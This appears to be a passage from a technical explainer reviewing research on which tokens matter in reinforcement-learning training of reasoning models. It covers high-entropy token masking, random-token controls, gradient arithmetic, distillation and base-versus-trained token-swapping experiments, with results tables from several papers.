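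The sharp rises also weren't always at the conceptually hard steps. In a problem about walking speed, a small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the speed, which barely improved its chance of answering correctly. That chance rose much more when the model put the speed back into an equation and added up the time. Such a turning point shows where a particular model tends to make mistakes, and another model might have its turning point elsewhere or have none.

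Wrong answers give the clearest comparison between sudden and gradual change. Du and colleagues call a rise sudden if one step provides at least half of it. With thinking off, 48% to 56% of wrong responses reached their answer through a sudden rise, and 39% to 46% through a gradual one. With thinking on, the change was less concentrated in single steps, with 24% of wrong responses sudden and 59% gradual. The thinking figures come from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, but its long traces are the closest match to those in the retention tests.

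In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, the researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied progressively longer opening sections of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts from each section. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually over the whole trace. A search for individual consequential steps could therefore find none in such a trace, even though the text as a whole changed the answer.

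## Does training on only the top 20% of tokens support the rule?

A step can have a high advantage only where the model might easily have written something else. The model may also have the most to learn there. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (NeurIPS 2025) by restricting RLVR to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Training on those tokens alone produced all of the usual improvement and sometimes more.

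This supports an 80/20 rule for learning only if some other fifth of the tokens would have done worse.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model in RLVR writes eight responses to the same problem, and the checking program finds that two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

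This advantage applies to the whole response, unlike the advantage of a single step in a resampling experiment. Every token in the response gets the same value, whether it opens a new line of attack or is a comma. Training then makes the tokens of right responses more probable and those of wrong responses less probable. Apart from some limits on how far one update can go, it tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}\,A_i .$$

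Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. The fraction compares the probability of token $o_{i,t}$ under the model in training with its probability when the model wrote it. The mask $m_{i,t}$ determines whether the token counts, and is always 1 in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues changed only the mask:

$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H_{i,t} \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

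where $H_{i,t}$ is the token's entropy and $\tau$ is the threshold that 20% of the tokens in the batch reach.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

They trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with an RLVR method called DAPO. They then tested each model on six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and average response length in tokens.

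| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The gain grows with model size, from half a point to 4.1 points, and varies across benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the two AIME sets account for three-quarters of the total gain. The largest single gain, 11.04 points on AIME25, is about three of that competition's 30 problems. On MATH500, where the model already scored above 94%, the gain was half a point. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so we can't tell from the table how much of each gain would recur if the models were trained again.

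The models trained on the top 20% of tokens also write responses that are 24% to 61% longer. Longer responses tend to help with hard problems, so some of the improvement may come from the extra length. When Wang and colleagues continued training the largest model with a limit of 29,696 tokens per response instead of 20,480, its AIME24 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

Wang and colleagues also tried other fractions. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well with the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. They describe performance as largely insensitive to the exact fraction, so 20% is not a special cutoff here. Because the top 50% contains the top 20%, a good result at 50% also doesn't show whether training on the extra 30% helped.

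When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the bottom 80% of tokens, it performed far worse than when they trained it on all tokens. They conclude that the high-entropy tokens are responsible for nearly all of the improvement from RLVR.

Some evidence for the rule comes from outside mathematics and Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, when trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens than when trained on all of them. Llama-3.1-8B could solve only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct responses from a Qwen model. Training on the top 20% then also gave better results than training on all tokens, but they consider this result less convincing because both versions scored low on AIME24.

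### What would a random fifth have done?

The preprint compares training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy with training on all tokens, the bottom 80%, and other top fractions, but not with training on a random 20%. The appendix contains only pictures of token entropy in a long response. The missing comparison matters most for the 8-billion-parameter model, where training on the top 20% only matched training on all tokens. Almost any 20% could do the same if the full set contains far more tokens than a good update requires.

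In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, also with DAPO. In a first experiment on part of their data, the model scored 42.60% after training on a random 20% of tokens and 43.55% after training on all of them. Training on the random 20% gave 97.8% of the full score, but its share of the *improvement* must be lower, because both scores include what the model could already do before training.

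A second experiment used the full training set and added the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The last column includes the spread across repeated runs.

| Tokens used for training | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

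Training on the high-entropy fifth of tokens again matched training on the full set, but the random fifth scored only 0.65 points lower than the high-entropy fifth, a gap smaller than the spread in either one's scores. The high-entropy fifth did better than the random fifth on three benchmarks but much worse on AIME, where Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains.

Li and colleagues' models were much weaker overall. Trained on all tokens, Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 33% on AIME24 and 25% on AIME25, while Li and colleagues' scored 5.8% on AIME. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and accepted only answers that matched the reference string exactly, so an equivalent fraction written differently would count as wrong. They also chose the top 20% of tokens within each response rather than across the batch. Their AIME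 result in particular may not hold for longer and more successful training.

### Why random tokens work

Each token contributes a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase that token's term in the objective. If $g_t$ is the gradient from token $t$ and there are $T$ tokens, the full update follows their average:

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t .$$

Now keep each token with probability $p$ and average over the ones that remain. The result differs from draw to draw, but it is centred on the full average, so it is (almost exactly) an *unbiased* estimate. Li and colleagues derive the expected squared error:

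$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\text{rand}} - g\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,T}\,\overline{V},$$

where $\overline{V}$ is the mean squared length of the individual gradients.

For $p$ = 0.2 the squared error is $4\overline{V}/T$, which shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose a typical token's gradient is 50 times as long as the true update, which is the average gradient, because the tokens' gradients mostly cancel out. In a single response of 1,000 tokens, the typical error is then $\sqrt{4 \times 2{,}500 / 1{,}000}$, or about 3.2 times the length of the true update, so the estimate is nearly useless. In a batch of 256,000 tokens, the error is about a fifth of that length.

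Similarly, counting a random fifth of the ballots in an election will usually show who won, but that doesn't mean the other ballots made no difference.

The argument doesn't extend to subsets chosen by a property of the tokens, and several of those did badly. Training on the first 20% of each response almost completely failed. Training on the last 20% worked better but stayed well below the full set. Li and colleagues also ranked tokens by *attention entropy*, which measures how widely a token's attention is spread over the earlier text and has little to do with uncertainty about the next token. Training on the 20% with the most concentrated attention averaged 31.72%. When they trained on the 20% with the most diffuse attention, five of eight runs collapsed, for example into very short responses.

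A model can learn from a fifth of the tokens if that fifth is representative or if it contains most of what there is to learn. The results at 8 billion parameters don't clearly separate these explanations. But the larger models in Wang and colleagues' study did better when trained on the high-entropy fifth than on all the tokens. A random fifth only approximates the full update with added noise, so there is little reason to expect it to gain four points. Training on a random fifth at 14 or 32 billion parameters, with repeated runs to show how much the scores vary, would settle whether it can.

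### Text mathematics and visual reasoning

In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared high-entropy selection with random selection in two experiments, and high entropy had a much clearer advantage in one than in the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 54,400 text mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24. They also trained the instruction-following version of that model on 2,100 problems with images and tested it on five visual benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs per condition.

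| Tokens used for training | Text, highest entropy | Text, random | Visual, highest entropy | Visual, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.67 | 14.13 | 56.12 | 55.75 |
| 20% | 21.38 | 16.42 | 56.24 | 56.04 |
| 40% | 19.95 | 16.06 | 56.51 | 56.06 |
| 80% | 19.61 | 17.40 | 56.20 | 56.07 |
| All | 19.98 | 19.98 | 56.53 | 56.53 |

On text mathematics, training on the high-entropy fifth of tokens beat training on a random fifth by five points, or about one and a half AIME problems. The worst of the three high-entropy runs (20.01%) was better than the best random run (17.20%). The standard deviations, recalculated from the individual runs, were about 1.0 and 0.6 points; the paper lists 1.06 and 0.42, which are variances. The three runs with all tokens differed by only 1.2 points. If Wang and colleagues' runs were about as stable, their gains of 8 and 11 points on the two AIME sets were more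 than noise.

The random results don't fit the theory, though. Dropping a random fifth of the tokens should hardly matter, since the error term is 16 times smaller at 80% than at 20%. Yet it lowered accuracy from 19.98% to 17.40%, and keeping only a random 20% lowered it by just one more point. Something other than sampling noise seems to have lowered accuracy in the random runs, and it may account for part of the five-point gap.

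On the visual benchmarks, training on the highest-entropy 20% of tokens beat training on a random 20% by only 0.20 points, and the runs overlapped. Both did slightly worse than training on all tokens. Before training, the model averaged 52.18% on the same five benchmarks, according to Jin and colleagues' main results. If the two evaluations are comparable, training on all tokens added 4.35 points, the high-entropy 20% added 4.06, and the random 20% added 3.86, or 89% of the improvement from all tokens.

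Jin and colleagues argue that entropy fails here because it misses tokens that depend on the image. They added noise to each image and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted at every position. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy included only 59% of the fifth with the largest shifts. A word can depend on the image and still have low entropy, because the image can make it easy to predict.

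This may explain why high-entropy tokens did worse than the full set. It doesn't explain why they barely beat random ones, because a random fifth would miss far more of the image-dependent tokens, containing only 20% of them. The visual experiment also used much less training data, a different training procedure, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response instead of 10,240. Any of these could have narrowed the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

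### Why training on confident tokens fails

Performance collapses when a model is trained on only the bottom 80% of tokens, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that low-entropy tokens are unimportant. By simple arithmetic, a model should learn little from tokens it already predicts confidently, however much those tokens matter to the reasoning.

A model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has just written token $k$, which had probability $p_k$. To make $k$ more probable, training raises its score in proportion to $1 - p_k$ and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's probability $p_j$. The gradient with respect to the scores therefore has length

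$$\sqrt{(1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} p_j^2}.$$

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, writing the likely one gives a length of 0.0014, while if each has a probability of 0.5, the length is 0.71, about 500 times as long. The advantage multiplies both lengths, but it is the same for every token in the response, so it can't offset the difference.

A model that multiplies reliably therefore learns almost nothing from products like those in the trace about 66666, even if it needs them to reach the answer.

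This also explains much of the high-entropy mask's success. The mask approximates the full update by leaving out many terms that were close to zero, whereas a random mask does so by sampling the terms fairly. However, the bottom 80% also includes many moderately uncertain tokens, whose terms are not negligible.

Li and colleagues also trained on only the most confident tokens, the 20% with the lowest entropy. These tokens produce tiny gradients, so training on them should leave a model roughly as it was. Scores did stay very low on most measures, but the responses also shrank to almost nothing, which tiny gradients alone don't explain. The likely reason is the optimizer, AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. If every gradient in a run is tiny, AdamW still takes steps of ordinary size, and the direction of those steps may depend on a few rare, surprising tokens.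 The result shows that confident tokens are a poor basis for training by themselves, but not how much they add alongside the others.

They ran a similar test with the 20% of tokens with the smallest loss, and those runs also stayed near zero. This supports the gradient account less directly, because the fraction in the objective equals 1 for every token before the first update in a batch. All the tokens in a response then have a loss of the same size, however much their gradients differ.

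### Why leaving tokens out might help

Small gradients can explain why dropping confident tokens does little harm, but not why the larger Qwen3 models did better without those tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask preserves exploration, meaning variety in the model's attempts. Average entropy during training was higher with the top 20% than with 10%, 50% or 100%. Variety matters because the model learns nothing from a problem if all of its attempts get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero.

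Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, derive when an update reduces variety. They measure it by a relative of ordinary entropy, $\mathcal{H}_2 = -\ln \beta$, where $\beta = \sum_j p_j^2$ is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. If training raises the score of token $a$ by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$\Delta \mathcal{H}_2 \approx -2\Delta\, p_a\left(\frac{p_a}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

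Rewarding token $a$ reduces variety if $p_a$ is greater than $\beta$ and increases it if $p_a$ is smaller. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, $\beta$ is 0.815, so rewarding the first token makes the model more predictable and rewarding either of the others makes it less so. Since a model mostly writes its likely tokens, training on successful responses tends to narrow its choices.

On this explanation, the mask helps by slowing that narrowing, and training on the tokens it leaves out may make the model's predictions overconfident too early. That would be useful to know about training, but it would not show that the remaining fifth of tokens contains nearly all of the reasoning.

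### Confident tokens that still teach

A model can still have something to learn from low-entropy tokens, because it can be confidently wrong. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TIP* using *on-policy distillation*. A small student model writes the response, then learns to match a stronger teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position. Unlike RLVR, this gives separate feedback on each token, so the researchers can tell confident mistakes from confident successes.

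Tokens on which the student was confident and the teacher agreed made up about 40% to 47% of the total, and Xu and colleagues expect them to carry almost no signal. Tokens on which the student was confident and the teacher disagreed made up 3% to 15%. They ranked tokens by a combination of confidence and disagreement, trained only on the top 10%, and compared the result with two alternatives. One was training on all tokens, and the other was a 10% sample that favoured high-entropy tokens. These are the accuracies on MATH-500, in per cent:

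| Teacher and student | All tokens | 10%, confident but disputed | 10%, favouring high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

Training on a tenth of the tokens, chosen for *low* entropy and high disagreement, came within a point of training on the full set for every pair. Neither way of choosing the tenth was consistently better. On a test where a student planned travel itineraries, training on 20% of tokens, also chosen for low entropy and high disagreement, beat training on all tokens. The score rose from 11.7% to 12.6% with one teacher and from 12.8% to 13.6% with another. Xu and colleagues suggest that a single confident mistake, such as booking a venue that is closed, can ruin a whole plan.

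Distillation can correct such mistakes directly because the teacher's probabilities indicate a better token. RLVR lacks this information, and a model that writes the same wrong token 99.9% of the time hardly ever produces the alternative that would earn a reward. The finding is therefore consistent with the training results of Wang and colleagues, but it shows that entropy isn't a general measure of how much a model can learn from a token.

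Feng and colleagues looked for a better way to choose tokens for RLVR. They compared the next-token probabilities at each position with the average over the response and trained on the 10% of positions that differed most. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised pass@4 (the share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts) by an average of 4.98 points compared with training on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The criterion can select positions where the model confidently predicts an unusual token as well as positions where it is uncertain, so the result is evidence against relying on entropy alone, but not specifically evidence for training on low-entropy tokens.

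Jin and colleagues also found useful training signal outside the top fifth. They ranked tokens by entropy multiplied by sensitivity to the image, and trained on the top 20% with a larger set of visual problems. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 50.07% before training to 58.82%, compared with 57.11% when they trained on all tokens. Training on only the bottom 80% raised accuracy to 53.60%, about half the improvement from training on all tokens.

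Li and colleagues got their best average, 37.40%, without discarding any tokens. Early in training, they gave more weight to tokens with concentrated attention, then later shifted the weight towards tokens with diffuse attention.

### Learning from a token and depending on it

All of these experiments are about which tokens teach a model. None of them shows which tokens an answer depends on.

During masked training, the model still writes the whole response, and each high-entropy token depends on the low-entropy tokens before it. The program checks a final answer that follows from all of these tokens. Updates from the selected tokens also change weights that the model uses for every token, so training on the top 20% can make the model better at writing the other 80%.

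Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why the other tokens matter. They varied the *temperature* of a trained Qwen3-8B reasoning model separately for tokens above and below the entropy threshold, and measured accuracy on AIME. Raising the temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more at high-entropy tokens, which supports their description of these tokens as forks in the reasoning. But raising it did much more damage at low-entropy tokens, where it could reduce the output to nonsense.

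This is unsurprising given how temperature changes the odds. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, doubling the temperature changes the odds from 999:1 to about 32:1. Over a thousand such positions, the model would make about 31 errors instead of one. It has little left to learn at these positions because it nearly always gets them right, but its reasoning fails when it gets them wrong.

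In retention tests, Qwen3 models answered about as well after Huang, Lu and Zhang removed the most uncertain tokens from finished traces. So the tokens that were most useful for training Qwen3 models may be among the easiest to delete once the reasoning is complete. Entropy may not be a useful guide for pruning whole steps. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that pruning steps by entropy was no better than pruning them at random in any setting tested.

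## How many token choices separate a trained model from its base model?

Comparing a model before and after RLVR is another way to look for decisive tokens. If the two versions would choose differently at only a few positions, those choices must account for the improvement. Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* (ICLR 2026) by letting one version write and substituting the other's choices at selected tokens. In one experiment, replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to match the trained model's accuracy.

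This is good evidence that RLVR changes few of a model's token choices. The other 96% of tokens may be necessary to the trace, because the model still generates them and uses them as context for later tokens.

### Where the two versions disagree

Meng and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions. One was trained with DAPO, the method used in the experiments on high-entropy tokens. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a method that keeps the model closer to the base model than DAPO does.

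Each trained version wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem. The researchers then computed both models' next-token probabilities at each position in the same text. If these are $P$ and $Q$, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between them is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the resampling experiments. The result is 0 if the models agree completely and ln 2, or 0.693, if they have no candidate tokens in common. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4. If the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.086. If it gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is only 0.020.

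For DAPO, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions. For SimpleRL, the figure was more than 98%.

The method misses some differences because the researchers compared only the most likely tokens at each position, those that together held 70% of the probability. If the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.72 and the trained model gives it 0.99, "So" is the only token kept for either model, and the measured divergence is zero. But the same pattern appeared when they used estimates of the full probabilities, so the cutoff doesn't explain it.

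Even where the two models' predictions clearly differed, training had mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. DAPO also changed some choices where the base model had put high probability on one token, so the changes from training aren't limited to high-entropy positions.

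When the team instead trained the same base model to imitate 42,000 written solutions, the changes were larger and affected more positions. The distilled models in the retention test also learned by imitation, so we can't assume they differ from their base models at only a few positions.

### Swapping the choices

In the main experiment, the base model writes the response, except that the trained model draws the next token whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold. On AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 for SimpleRL and 0.08 for DAPO. In the reverse experiment, the two models swap roles.

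The table shows how many tokens had to change before accuracy reached the other model's level, with accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Writer | Takes over | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 3.86% (38) | 8.23 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.23 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 5% (29) | 25.52 | under 8.3 |
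| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 10.1% (173) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 1.53% (13) | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 6.47% (230) | 5 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 4.73% (31) | 12.71 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 9.89% (181) | 32 | under 4.5 |

These counts leave out cases where the second model drew the same token as the first. With those included, SimpleRL supplied the token at 7.6% of positions on AIME 2024 and DAPO at 11.9%.

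The stronger model's advantage depends on many more token choices. On AIME 2024, DAPO's percentage is only twice SimpleRL's, but its count is seven times as high because the responses were longer. The percentages and counts imply lengths of roughly 1,000 tokens with SimpleRL's help and 3,600 with DAPO's. DAPO's threshold was stricter, so the threshold can't explain its higher count.

Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps, after which the base model had to finish alone. Accuracy rose steadily as they raised the cap. They conclude that the gains are spread over many decision points, which may be right. But average accuracy over 30 problems would also rise smoothly if a single token decided each response, as long as that token came early in some responses and late in others. Raising the cap also allows swaps later in the response, so this test can't separate the effect of the number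 of swaps from the effect of their position.

### What happens with random swaps?

Meng and colleagues tested random positions for DAPO on AIME 2024, and accuracy improved only slowly as the number of swaps grew. This is a weak control, because a swap does almost nothing where the models agree. If 12% of positions pass the disagreement threshold and the trained model chooses the token at 410 random positions, the models will clearly disagree at only about 49 of them.

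Swapping in tokens at random positions can help a lot if they come from a much stronger model. Shen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model assist a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The small model averaged 13.0% on six mathematics benchmarks by itself. Its average rose to 26.4% when the large model wrote a random quarter of the tokens, and to 25.7% when the large model wrote the first quarter. Choosing the positions with the most disagreement worked better, giving 29.1% with only about 4% of the tokens replaced.

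How much of the gap those 4% closed depends on the measure. Shen and colleagues report 91% recovery relative to a reasoning model of the same size as the base model, measured by the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts. By average accuracy, the same intervention closed 53% of the gap, raising accuracy from 13.0% to 29.1%, compared with 43.4% for the reasoning model.

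Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, used a different control, which kept the positions and changed the tokens. They compared four pairs of base and trained models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500. Each model always chose its most probable token, and the two models' choices differed at about 1% to 4% of positions. Inserting the trained model's choice at each of those positions made the base model match the trained model's accuracy exactly. For the control, the researchers inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 candidates at the same positions, and accuracy was no better than the base model's own and often worse.

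The exact match follows from the design. The software inserts the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree, and the base model already writes that token everywhere else. The output would match the trained model's response even if the models disagreed at 90% of positions, so the informative result is the disagreement rate of 1% to 4%.

The random control is also weak. A random pick from the 19 alternatives has an average rank of 11, while the trained model's choice averaged between 2.1 and 2.4. The control rules out the idea that any change at these positions helps, but inserting the base model's second choice would be a fairer test.

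In another experiment in the same paper, Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the models disagreed. This left disagreements at more confident positions uncorrected, so matching the trained model's accuracy wasn't guaranteed. Accuracy still matched the trained model's for one pair of models, came close for another, and rose substantially for the other two. The trained model supplied only 1.2% to 8.3% of the tokens.

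### Separating the opening from later choices

The most careful controls come from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with RLVR, with 16 attempts at each of the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. Where the two models' top choices for the next token differ, they insert the trained model's choice. Everywhere else the base model samples as usual, so the response can depart from anything the trained model would have written.

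Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its gain over the base model (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, recovery ranged from 86.5% to 106.6% across three pairs of models, one of them based on Llama.

Every response with swaps began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how much the base model gained from that word alone, and how much it gained from writing its own first choice wherever the two models differed.

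| Condition | Accuracy on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
| The same, with the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.74 |
| The trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.44 |
| Trained model | 19.32 |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Using the base model's first choice where the two models disagreed added another 16%, but that 1.5-point increase could be noise, since the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs. Using the trained model's later choices instead added a further 40%. So less than half of the gain clearly depends on which later tokens the trained model preferred.

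The opening may matter partly because of a problem with the prompt. In 43% of responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format rather than starting a solution. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also found that base and trained models differ most at the first two positions, and that forcing a short opening recovered most of the training gain on MATH-500. Later choices seem to matter more on the harder AIME problems.

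### Why there is no single number of critical tokens

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from the Qwen Pilot Team, compared several rules for choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace with the trained model's choices. Depending on the rule, the base model matched the trained model on AIME 2024 after 5% to 30% of its tokens were replaced.

The most efficient rule needed about 10%. It looks at the token $y$ that the base model has just drawn and calculates

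$$\Delta = \ln P_{\text{trained}}(y) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(y).$$

If $\Delta$ is far enough below zero, the trained model draws a replacement. At the earlier position, the base model gives "So" 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the base model draws "So", $\Delta$ is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, which may trigger a swap. If it draws "Wait", $\Delta$ is +0.69 and the token stays. A rule based on divergence would let the trained model choose in both cases, so it uses some swaps on tokens that the trained model already favours.

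Many of the swapped tokens probably make no difference either. Zhang and colleagues counted roughly 250 replacements per response. They examined 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as "perhaps" to "maybe". Another 12% involved mathematical typesetting, 2.2% were numbers, and 2.1% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

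Shen and colleagues found a much larger role for planning words such as "first", "check" and "wait", which made up a third of the tokens from the large model that they could classify. Their word lists covered only planning and calculation, so this share leaves out most ordinary wording.

Making the base model use words that the trained model uses often doesn't reproduce the gain from training. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a simple rule, its accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. The trained model used the word about 5.7 times per response and did well. In a separate test with a different rule, all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong.

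### What the other 96% does

Comparing a trained model with its base model leaves out whatever the two share. If both can multiply, they will produce the same products in a solution, and the swapping experiment will not count those products as important, even if the answer depends on them. Similarly, two drafts of a contract might differ in only 4% of their words, and those words might determine who has to pay, but nobody could enforce them without the rest of the contract.

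The 90.5% recovery is therefore a share of the 9.3-point gap between the two models, not of the reasoning in a response or of the trained model's accuracy.

Disrupting token choices where the models agree can also hurt performance, as Wang and colleagues found when they raised the temperature at low-entropy tokens. The swapping experiments leave most of these positions unchanged because both models already choose the same token there.

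The contract comparison fails in one respect, because changing a token also changes the text that follows. With swaps, responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the 3,248 the base model averaged alone. The base model wrote about 96% of that text, or nearly 6,000 tokens. The swapped tokens led it to write much more than it would have alone, and the improvement in accuracy came from the whole response.

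A small rate of disagreement also adds up over a long response. If two models choose different tokens at 4% of positions, independently at each position, the chance that they agree throughout a 100-token passage is $0.96^{100}$, or 1.7%. If each model continued from its own text, they would soon produce different solutions. The disagreement rate stays low partly because both models are given the same text, including the tokens already swapped in. It fell from 6.0% in the first tenth of a response to between 3% and 4% in the second half, perhaps because the base model was by then continuing in the trained model's style.

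One problem in Zhang and colleagues' study was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model got it wrong in all 16 attempts. When some of its tokens were swapped for the trained model's, it was right in 10. In one of those responses, 84 of the 2,085 tokens came from the trained model and the rest from the base model. The response split the solutions into two families, counted 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, and added them to get 118.

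At that point the base model's most likely next token started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for pairs that belonged to both families. The check found one, (0, 0), and corrected the total from 118 to 117. Without "Wait", the base model might have stopped at 118, but "Wait" helped only because the two counts had already been written. A retention test that kept only the 84 borrowed tokens would probably drop the counts.
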